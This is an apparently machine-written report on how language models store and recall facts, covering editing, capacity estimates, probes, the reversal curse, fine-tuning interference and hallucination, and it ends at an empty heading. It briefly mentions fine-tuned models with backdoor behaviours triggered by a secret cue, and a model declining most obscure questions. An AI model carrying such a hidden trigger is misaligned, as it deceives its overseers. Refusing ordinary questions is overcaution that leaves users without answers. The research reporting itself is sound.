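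With 10% of the facts changed, the transformer scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether the edits worked, carried over to other wordings and left the remaining facts unchanged. AlphaEdit, the best of the methods for editing the existing MLP, scored 0.550. Predictions of words that weren't facts hardly changed.

The comparison gives swapping an advantage because the builder of the new MLP has a complete list of the facts it should store. Nobody has such a list for a large model trained on web text, and that model's MLPs also do much besides storing facts. The result therefore supports designing models with replaceable memory more than it supports editing the models companies use today.

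### What very small models can show

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and didn't tune the training settings enough. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random triples, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, and looked for the smallest model that learned them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Since the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, this sounds far better than 2 bits per weight.

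But their count of weights leaves out the embedding table, which holds a trained vector for each person, place or relation. In their experiments the table grew with the number of facts. Storing random facts takes a minimum number of bits, and the other weights can hold only a limited number, so when there were many facts, most of the information must have been in the table. A real language model has no such entry for each person, because it builds names from a fixed vocabulary of tokens.

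The biography experiments avoid this problem by counting the embeddings that the data use, but their conditions still differ greatly from those of deployed models. Their facts are independent of each other, while real facts often help to predict one another. The models also had nothing to learn except biographies, and all the useful facts in a dataset appeared equally often. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is good evidence of what training can achieve under favourable conditions, but not of how much of its capacity a particular large model has used.

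### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applied the idea of limited capacity to deployed models. Many companies don't publish the size of their models. If obscure facts take up weights and can't be worked out by reasoning, a test of them should give some indication of a model's size.

Li collected 1,400 questions, such as what year a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist's research field is, and used six models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of difficulty. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model can answer it and the second can't. Questions that none of the six can answer form the seventh tier.

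Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The logarithm of a model's size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

Estimating a model's size from its accuracy is much less precise than predicting accuracy from size, because one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to a 16% difference in size. The 90% error band runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion weights, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

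Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two problems with the first version, released in April 2026. Its code replaced negative scores with zero, although the paper denied this, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from almost 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the study had taken about four days, with AI agents doing much of the work, and that it couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes 89 faulty questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers that had caused the negative scores.

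Another finding, about mixture-of-experts models, looks more solid. Their total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41). This fits the biography experiments, where a model with 32 experts in each layer used under 9% of its weights at a time, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per weight.

Models of a given size also haven't measurably gained knowledge over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, accuracy at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC checked the original version of the knowledge result in several ways, and it held up each time. A company that replaces a large model with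 a newer, smaller one may therefore get equally good reasoning but lose obscure facts.

### Does the score measure capacity?

Li's choice of questions explains part of the close fit. Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller model in the ladder answered them and a larger one didn't, which suggested they were probably ambiguous. Dropping them also favours questions on which larger models do better. But selection can't explain the whole fit, because scores on SimpleQA, a factual test made by other researchers, also followed model size closely (R² = 0.904), though with only ten models.

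A more basic problem is that all 1,400 answers, at 10 bits each, would fit into only about 7,000 weights. The estimate assumes that a model that knows these facts also knows a similar share of other equally obscure facts, and that companies train models of the same size on similar text. Larger models often see more text too, so their better scores could partly come from seeing the facts more often, not just from having more room to store them.

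The score also depends on whether a model recalls what it has stored and whether it gives an answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it could reason before answering. Li's formula would therefore estimate it to be about 12 times as large, even though its weights were the same. On average, reasoning added only 2.3 points. Refusals lower the score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. Li therefore treats the size estimates for models that often refuse as lower limits.

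The questions therefore measure recall under particular conditions. That is still useful for comparing models. If newer training methods stored facts much more compactly, the lack of progress among models of the same size would be hard to explain. But it's possible that companies haven't tried to teach small models more obscure facts.

### Size, frequency and invented answers

A fact's chance of being recalled also depends on how often it appears in the training text. Li found that Wikipedia page views were a better predictor of which of 78 entities the models could recall facts about than the number of languages with an article on the entity. Fame helps with some facts more than others. For the most prominent entities, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't include the year it opened.

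Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service checked whether the references existed. Each reference got a score from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 models that aren't mixtures of experts, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

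Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For their most common and rarest topics, the formula predicts these scores:

| Weights | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
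| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Multiplying a model's weights by ten helps about as much as multiplying the number of works on a topic by 1,600. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation, and size and frequency together explained 60%. Models of the same size still differed by up to 0.23, presumably because they were trained differently.

The errors also changed with model size. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights were the same book with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights gave 236 references but used only 62 first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in every topic. Larger models more often named a real paper but got a detail wrong. The real papers they named were also more obscure, with a median of 806 citations for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, compared with 2,419 for the version with 8 billion.

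Smith and colleagues explain this by interference. They suggest that frequent facts leave a stronger signal and that larger models have less cross-talk. This fits the theory of Garcia and colleagues, but the data can't confirm it, because the number of works on a topic doesn't measure how often a model saw any one of them. A large topic also gives the model more papers to choose its ten from. One of the researchers also co-founded the checking service, although the others tested it against human judgements and found 94% agreement.

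Enlarging a model is an expensive way to improve its scores on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, and by the formula a model would need tens of trillions to score 0.90. Smith and colleagues recommend giving the model documents to consult instead.

Size and frequency help predict whether a model knows an answer, but not whether it will decline to answer when it doesn't. Smith and colleagues' prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, which left little room to express doubt. In Li's test, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to answer an obscure question correctly, it gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time. For the smallest GPT-5 models, which refused far more often, the figure was 3% to 4%.

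## Facts a model has stored but cannot state

A model can give a wrong answer about an obscure fact even when the fact is stored in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with invented biographies, in a study that came before the one measuring capacity. Their models could recite a person's biography word for word and still fail to answer a question about where the person worked.

### Reciting without answering

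Researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of these people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models how to answer such questions, but they could only have learned the test answers from the biographies.

In the basic version, each person had one biography, and its six sentences always came in the same order. After pre-training, a model predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time, but it scored 9.7% on the test questions. Much of that score came from birth dates (33% correct), which always followed the name directly. A model with 682 million weights, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed on the test questions.

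The same facts became available when the training text varied more:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |
| One biography, fixed order, with questions about half of the people mixed into pre-training | 86.6% |

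To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes. A linear probe takes a vector of activations h and computes a score w · h + b for each possible answer, with a separate w and b for each. Training adjusts w and b while the language model stays almost unchanged. The researchers also allowed a small adjustment to the model's input vectors.

In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies of each person, the probe was almost always right even before the text had given any details about the person. Another probe, using the person's name alone, succeeded in much the same cases as the fine-tuned models.

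So the first model hadn't linked the employer to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta". In terms of the small memory described earlier, it had stored the employer under a key made from all the preceding text, and a question containing only the name matches that key poorly.

Training on several biographies of some people can also help a model answer questions about people with only one. When researchers added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people, and fine-tuned the model on questions about those 100,000, accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the text about them hadn't changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't help, so the model seems to have learned from the added biographies how to store this kind of text.

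Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that companies rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before pre-training. A small model can do the rewriting, because it doesn't need to have stored the facts itself. Famous facts already appear on the web in many wordings, so rewriting should matter most for obscure ones.

### What a probe can show

Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), asked whether a successful probe has found information in the model or has just learned the task. If the probe's training data pair Angela Merkel with German, the probe can memorise the pair, and it needs only a vector from the model that distinguishes Merkel from other people.

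"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label. The model can't contain those labels, so any success must come from the probe. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, the 95% is weak evidence that the model contains the information. Scores of 85% and 30% would be much stronger evidence.

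The biography experiment has a built-in control, because the people, facts and type of probe were the same for both models and only the training text differed. A probe that had memorised the employers should have done well on both models.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because it shows only that a linear probe can't read the information at the chosen place, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. In the first model, the employer probe failed at the person's name, even though the model had stored the employer in its weights and produced it at the right point in the biography.

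### Right answers that never come up

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for hidden knowledge in ordinary models, meaning facts that are easier to detect in a model's activations than in its output. They asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it wasn't among them.

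They then scored the answers in different ways and counted how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. The researchers show two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities put three pairs in the right order, asking the model whether each answer was correct put five in the right order, and the probe put all eight in the right order.

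On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers removed test questions from the probe's training data so that it couldn't have memorised the answers. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody appeared as one spouse in training and as the other in the test. They trained the probe mainly on questions that the model could answer, using wrong answers from the model itself, so that it would learn to compare answers and not just detect whether the model was sure.

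A probe could still use other clues. One that gave higher scores to answers sharing a word with the question would pick "Volvo Buses" without any knowledge of buses. Such clues probably don't explain the whole gap, because the gap appeared for all four kinds of question, including those about authors, where these clues should be rare.

Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list whenever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%.

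### From A to B but not back

Language models can sometimes recall a fact only in the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact came in 30 wordings, but always in the same order. When the training text gave the description first, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the text gave the name first, the model produced the description from the name 50% of the time, but it never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

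Training on other facts in both orders didn't help. But models can easily work out that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B", so the problem isn't a lack of logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments and traces the failure to the order of the training text.

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, which may add information about B to the model's representation of A. This training does not add information about A to the representation of B, because the model never has to predict A from B.

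The small memory with Merkel and Gates shows how this can happen. Multiplying its grid of weights by Merkel's key gives the value for German. If you swap the grid's rows and columns and multiply it by the value for German, you get Merkel's key back. The model only does the first multiplication, even though the weights contain what is needed for both.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. One block of the model's weights leads from A to B and another from B to A. Training only on the forward statement leaves the second block at zero, so the right answer to the reverse question scores no higher than a wrong one.

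Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved models' answers to reverse questions by also training them on text with its words in reverse order, keeping names intact. Another method hides some of the words and trains the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried this on the invented celebrities. Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights then answered 45% of the reverse questions correctly, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, answered 86.4%. Both scored zero if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for.

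The models that succeeded still seemed to store the two directions separately. Gemma's neuron activity for a fact was very different from its activity for the reverse, and a linear probe couldn't distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. The training seems to have added a second entry rather than making the first one reversible, though a more complicated connection between them is possible.

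The curse also seems to affect real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, correctly naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. They couldn't check its training data, but it probably contains far fewer texts that start from the parent.

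### Missing facts or failed recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors come from missing facts and how many from failed recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Their method uses only prompts, so it also works for closed models.

A fact counted as stored if the model could complete the original passage or answer a question that followed the passage's opening. It counted as known only if the model could answer four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse. To pass each test, the model had to get more than half of its gradable answers right.

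GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts when they had to answer directly. When they reasoned in writing, they failed on 11% to 12%. Among the smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

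The gap looks larger because the two tests aren't equally strict. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 93% chance of answering each question correctly would miss at least one question for about a quarter of the facts. The passage can also help the model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. But these definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even on questions in the original direction.

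GPT-5 recalled 74% on reverse questions. Reasoning narrowed the difference between the two directions from 9 points to 2, and in multiple-choice tests reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. These results don't establish Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that models have learned the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can recall the Boardwalk club from the band's name and check that it matches the question, which requires only the original direction. It can do the same while reasoning, if it generates Oasis as a candidate.

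Calderon and colleagues found near-complete storage of Wikipedia facts, which are fairly prominent. This may not hold for the much more obscure facts that Li used to estimate the size of models.

### Why writing helps with a simple fact

Surprisingly, reasoning helps with questions that need only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. They first replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. With this filler, the model's accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, up from 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on another, up from 45.7%. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The first reason therefore seems to be that extra tokens give the model more computation, which could help if it would otherwise run out of layers, as in the two-step questions about Dallas.

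But meaningless text never helped as much as real reasoning, and very long stretches of it made the answers worse again. The researchers therefore collected the related facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. When they put this short list in the prompt and turned reasoning off, the model regained most of the benefit. Related facts seem to help the model recall the one it needs. Invented facts can also mislead it, since reasoning that contained them was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

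Calderon and colleagues studied models trained to reason and found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they apparently hadn't stored. So reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Models don't always do this well by default. Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), report that reasoning models recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step, and that further training with rewards for right answers improved their recall.

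### One fact, several tasks

A model may also answer an open question correctly but get the same fact wrong in a multiple-choice test. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using six tasks that included completing a sentence, choosing from a list and judging whether a statement is true. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model got a fact right in one task but wrong in another task it had learned. If all tasks used one shared copy of the fact, the model should have got it right in both.

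This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a task counted as learned once the model got a quarter of the facts right. Some of the failures may just mean that the model was still bad at the task.

In four other models, they also searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads whose removal would damage the model's use of one fact in one task and little else. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing these parts lowered accuracy on the chosen fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by at most 8%.

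Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode facts separately for different tasks. Their experiment shows that a fact depends on different parts of the model in different tasks, but some of these parts could be reading out the same stored fact in different ways. The search also rewarded sets of parts that affected only one task, so it was bound to favour whatever separation exists. The researchers acknowledge that other parts may contribute to the same fact.

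The models depended less on any one of these sets when they reasoned in writing before answering. In one test, Gemma 2 had to name the country a landmark is in. Removing the parts for that task cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. But removing the parts for another task cut accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning and by 11% to 31% with it, which suggests that the model was using those parts while it reasoned.

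If a company's model gets a fact wrong, it is worth trying several kinds of prompt before concluding that the model needs new training data or more weights. The company could reword the question, reverse it, let the model reason, or give it the opening of a document that probably contained the fact. If one of these works reliably, and the prompt doesn't give the answer away, the fact is probably in the weights and better recall may be enough. If none works, supplying a document that states the fact is safer, but the fact could still be in the weights. This matters most when the company wants to erase it (see the case on erasing facts).

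## Invented films: where fine-tuning puts new facts

A model can use a fact it has never seen only if someone supplies a document containing it or trains the model further. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of further training using invented films. They fine-tuned models on records such as one saying that Sarah Alexander and Annette O'Toole star in a film called "The Day", then looked for the weight changes that let a model name the co-star. Invented facts are easier to study this way than Merkel's mother tongue because the original model lacks them, so whatever the fine-tuned model gained must lie in the difference between its weights and the original ones.

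### Swapping weights instead of activations

Activation patching can't isolate these changes, because a patched vector also includes what every earlier layer contributed. Suppose the prompt is "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with", and the original model answers "Annette" after it is given the fine-tuned model's vector at "with" from after layer 12. Layer 12 may have retrieved the name, or it may only have passed on information that attention moved from "Alexander" in layer 10.

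Nief and colleagues swap the weights that process the vectors, and leave the vectors themselves alone. For every weight matrix c and token position t, they choose

weights = original if γ(c, t) = 0, fine-tuned if γ(c, t) = 1

The model processes the prompt one token at a time, so the researchers can use the fine-tuned weights for "Sarah Alexander" and the original weights for every other token. Later tokens can still attend to the name and use any information the fine-tuned weights added there. The researchers can also swap in only the fine-tuned upper MLPs at the last token. If the model gives the right answer only after that swap, the fine-tuned MLPs do something that the original ones can't.

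A program generated records for 1,000 invented films, each with a title, two lead actors, a main character, a year, a genre, a city and box-office takings. Ten templates turned these records into about 10,000 training texts. Half were short articles, and the other half were questions with answers or single sentences. In the main version, the actors were real people. The models were GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8b, Gemma 1.1 with 2.2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1.2 billion.

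### Two routes to a co-star

All four models did almost as well when they used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token as when they used them everywhere. When they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except at those two places, they named almost no co-stars, like the original models.

When only the name gets the new weights, "with" is processed by the original weights, which contain nothing about the film. If the model still answers "Annette", the new weights must have added something about her to the vectors at "Sarah Alexander", which the original model can read out like any other fact. This is enrichment, the step that also seems to supply Merkel's mother tongue. When only the last token gets the new weights, the vectors at the name identify the actor but carry nothing about the film, so the model has to look up the co-star at "with", just before it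 answers. Nief and colleagues call this route "recall", but this report calls it "late recall" to distinguish it from recall in general.

The models relied on these routes to different degrees. Late recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment, and could often name the co-star when the last token used the original weights and all the other tokens used the fine-tuned weights. The other three models scored almost zero in that test. So the evidence that each route can be enough on its own comes from different models. Nief and colleagues can't say why the models differ, because both their architecture and their training data vary.

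The overall pattern held when the prompt was a question ending in "An actor named" and when the training texts gave real films the wrong casts. It also held when Gemma learned from 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, each with five rewordings. But with the Wikipedia articles, each route was weaker by itself, as it was when the researchers trained more gently and mixed in other text. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore depend more on both routes together than the main experiment suggests.

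The scoring was also generous, counting an answer as right if the correct token was among the five most probable. Nief and colleagues print five random examples from Gemma with the new weights used only at the last token. The right name is in the top five in four of them but comes first in only one. In one example the model gives "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, which still counts as right. With hundreds of possible names, this is far better than guessing, so late recall is real, but a user would mostly have seen a wrong answer.

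### What the late layers add

The researchers used the reversal curse to find the weights behind late recall. They trained a "task" model on texts that always named two actors in the same order, such as Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett, and a "relation" model on texts with both orders. When asked for Hartnett's co-star, the task model can handle that kind of sentence but can't supply Cruise's name.

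In Gemma and Llama, moving the MLPs and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers from the relation model to the task model, at the last token only, restored most of the missing performance. The output matrices transform what attention has collected before it enters the residual stream. Moving the weights that determine where attention looks made little difference, because both models had already learned that part. But a hybrid built on the original model needed those weights too, at both the name and the last token. The weights that direct attention therefore seem to learn the form of the task, while the late MLPs and output matrices seem to learn who starred with whom.

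This is stronger evidence about storage than patching gives, because the researchers moved the weights themselves and the fact transferred with them. But they moved weights for only one of the two routes, and they didn't find out which layers enrich the name.

Late recall may also limit what a model can do with a new fact. If the co-star's name appears only in the last few layers, the model has no layers left to look up where that person was born. This would fit Shi's argument that models fail two-step questions about fine-tuned facts because of the depth at which they can use those facts. Nief and colleagues tested only single-step questions.

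Enrichment shows that a new fact can use existing machinery, since the original weights can read it out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and similarly concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. However, their models had learned hidden behaviours, such as acting differently after a secret trigger, rather than new facts. A model can assemble a behaviour from concepts it already has, but the pairing of Sarah Alexander with Annette O'Toole is arbitrary, so the model has to learn at least that connection from scratch, even if it already has neurons for both actors.

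### Twenty facts in a row

Nief and colleagues taught their models all the films together, but a company that keeps a model up to date has to add facts as they arrive. Each round of training may damage what earlier rounds added. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

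They mostly used low-rank adapters (LoRA), a cheap and common form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

In this experiment, B had 16 columns and A had 16 rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. ROME's edit has the same form, but with one column and one row. After each fact, the researchers merged the adapter into W and started a new one.

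The experiment compared two sets of training texts for each fact, one that repeated the same statement in two formats and one with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions required the model to use the fact as well as state it, for example by deciding whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. A strict score required the right conclusion (no, the container would melt), while a lenient score also accepted an answer that only stated the fact.

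After one update with the repeated statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above the strict one. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, gave the same result as adapters. Repeating the statement for eight times as long didn't help the model use the fact.

The difference grew with each new fact. After the twentieth, these were the strict scores on the first nineteen:

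| Training with adapters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27% to 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

In the distillation runs, the teacher was the current model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without the prompt. The student did better when trained on its own answers, but direct training on varied examples still worked better. On a second set of facts, the model scored 2.9% after training on repeated statements and 36.8% after training on varied examples.

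Surprisingly, it hardly mattered how the model had learned the old fact. What mattered was how it learned the later ones. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and tried every combination:

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

One reason could be that training repeatedly on a single sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied text. O'Neill and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't control for it, so the benefit may come partly from smaller updates rather than from variety itself.

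They also tried to reduce interference between the adapters by penalising overlap between the directions that successive adapters read from. The overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical, but accuracy on earlier facts barely changed, at 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it. The starting overlap was already about what random directions would give in a model of this width, so there was little to remove. The test doesn't rule out other kinds of interference.

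The model may still store old facts it can no longer give as answers. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in the median case, the statement of that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact. The model seems to have lost access to the old fact and answered with material from a newer one. This evidence is indirect, because training on other odd statements might also make a statement of this kind more likely. A test that recovered the answer itself would be stronger evidence.

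Even the best method harmed the model in other ways. After twenty updates with varied examples, its average score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### Why new facts lead to invented answers

People who train chatbots have long suspected that teaching a model unfamiliar facts also teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and collected both its most likely answer and random samples. A fact counted as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

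The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it did learn them, it got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula describes its accuracy in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the set is unknown, the formula gives 40.1% when the model has learned all the known facts but only a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when the model has learned everything.

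Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best. After 50 passes, it correctly answered 55.8%. Training only on well-known facts for as long left this figure at 98.4%. But early stopping works by leaving most of the new facts unlearned, so it doesn't help someone who wants the model to learn them.

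Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same conflict with invented people. Fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what the model had learned about earlier ones, while the model took much longer to learn the new facts. Mixing old material into the training data only partly prevented the damage.

There are several possible causes. The model may have learned to answer whether or not it knows the answer, it may be running out of room to store facts, or the new facts may interfere with similar old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, distinguished between these causes by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B that made-up places lie in real countries. Some names were mixtures of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such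 as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million mixed names, its accuracy on real places that it had known fell by up to 39 points. With a million random identifiers it fell by no more than 4. If a lack of room or a habit of guessing were the main cause, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. Names in between, with some tokens replaced by random ones, did intermediate damage. These are the figures for 10,000 new facts:

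| New names | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is the same interference as between Merkel and Macron in the small memory. Storing Greece for "Bergadena" also pushes "Milan" towards Greece, and enough such pushes can make Greece a stronger answer than Italy. Kaplan and colleagues derive this for a simplified memory and say it predicts which names do more damage, but not how much they do. The interference also fits the wrong answers in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, many of which came from later facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that answers to newly learned facts become more probable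 even in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. In their main experiment, which used 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts, ordinary fine-tuning cost about 15 points on other facts that the model had known. One remedy was to train only the attention layers:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
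| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

This suits a company that wants to teach a model a format or tone without adding facts. It also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attention can store facts but seems to learn them more slowly than MLPs do.

The other remedy keeps the new facts. The researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on all the facts, with a penalty whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's. The drop in accuracy on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. This is also a form of distillation, but the frozen copy is a teacher that preserves old answers, whereas O'Neill and colleagues' teacher supplied the new fact. Low-rank adapters and penalties on changes to the weights left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%,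 compared with 91% for this method.

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions, where facts appear only in passing. The drop from the peak was 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with the frozen copy and 0.9 when only the attention weights changed. These results come from one round of training on a small model, and the remedies might work less well over months of repeated updates.

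### When to change the weights

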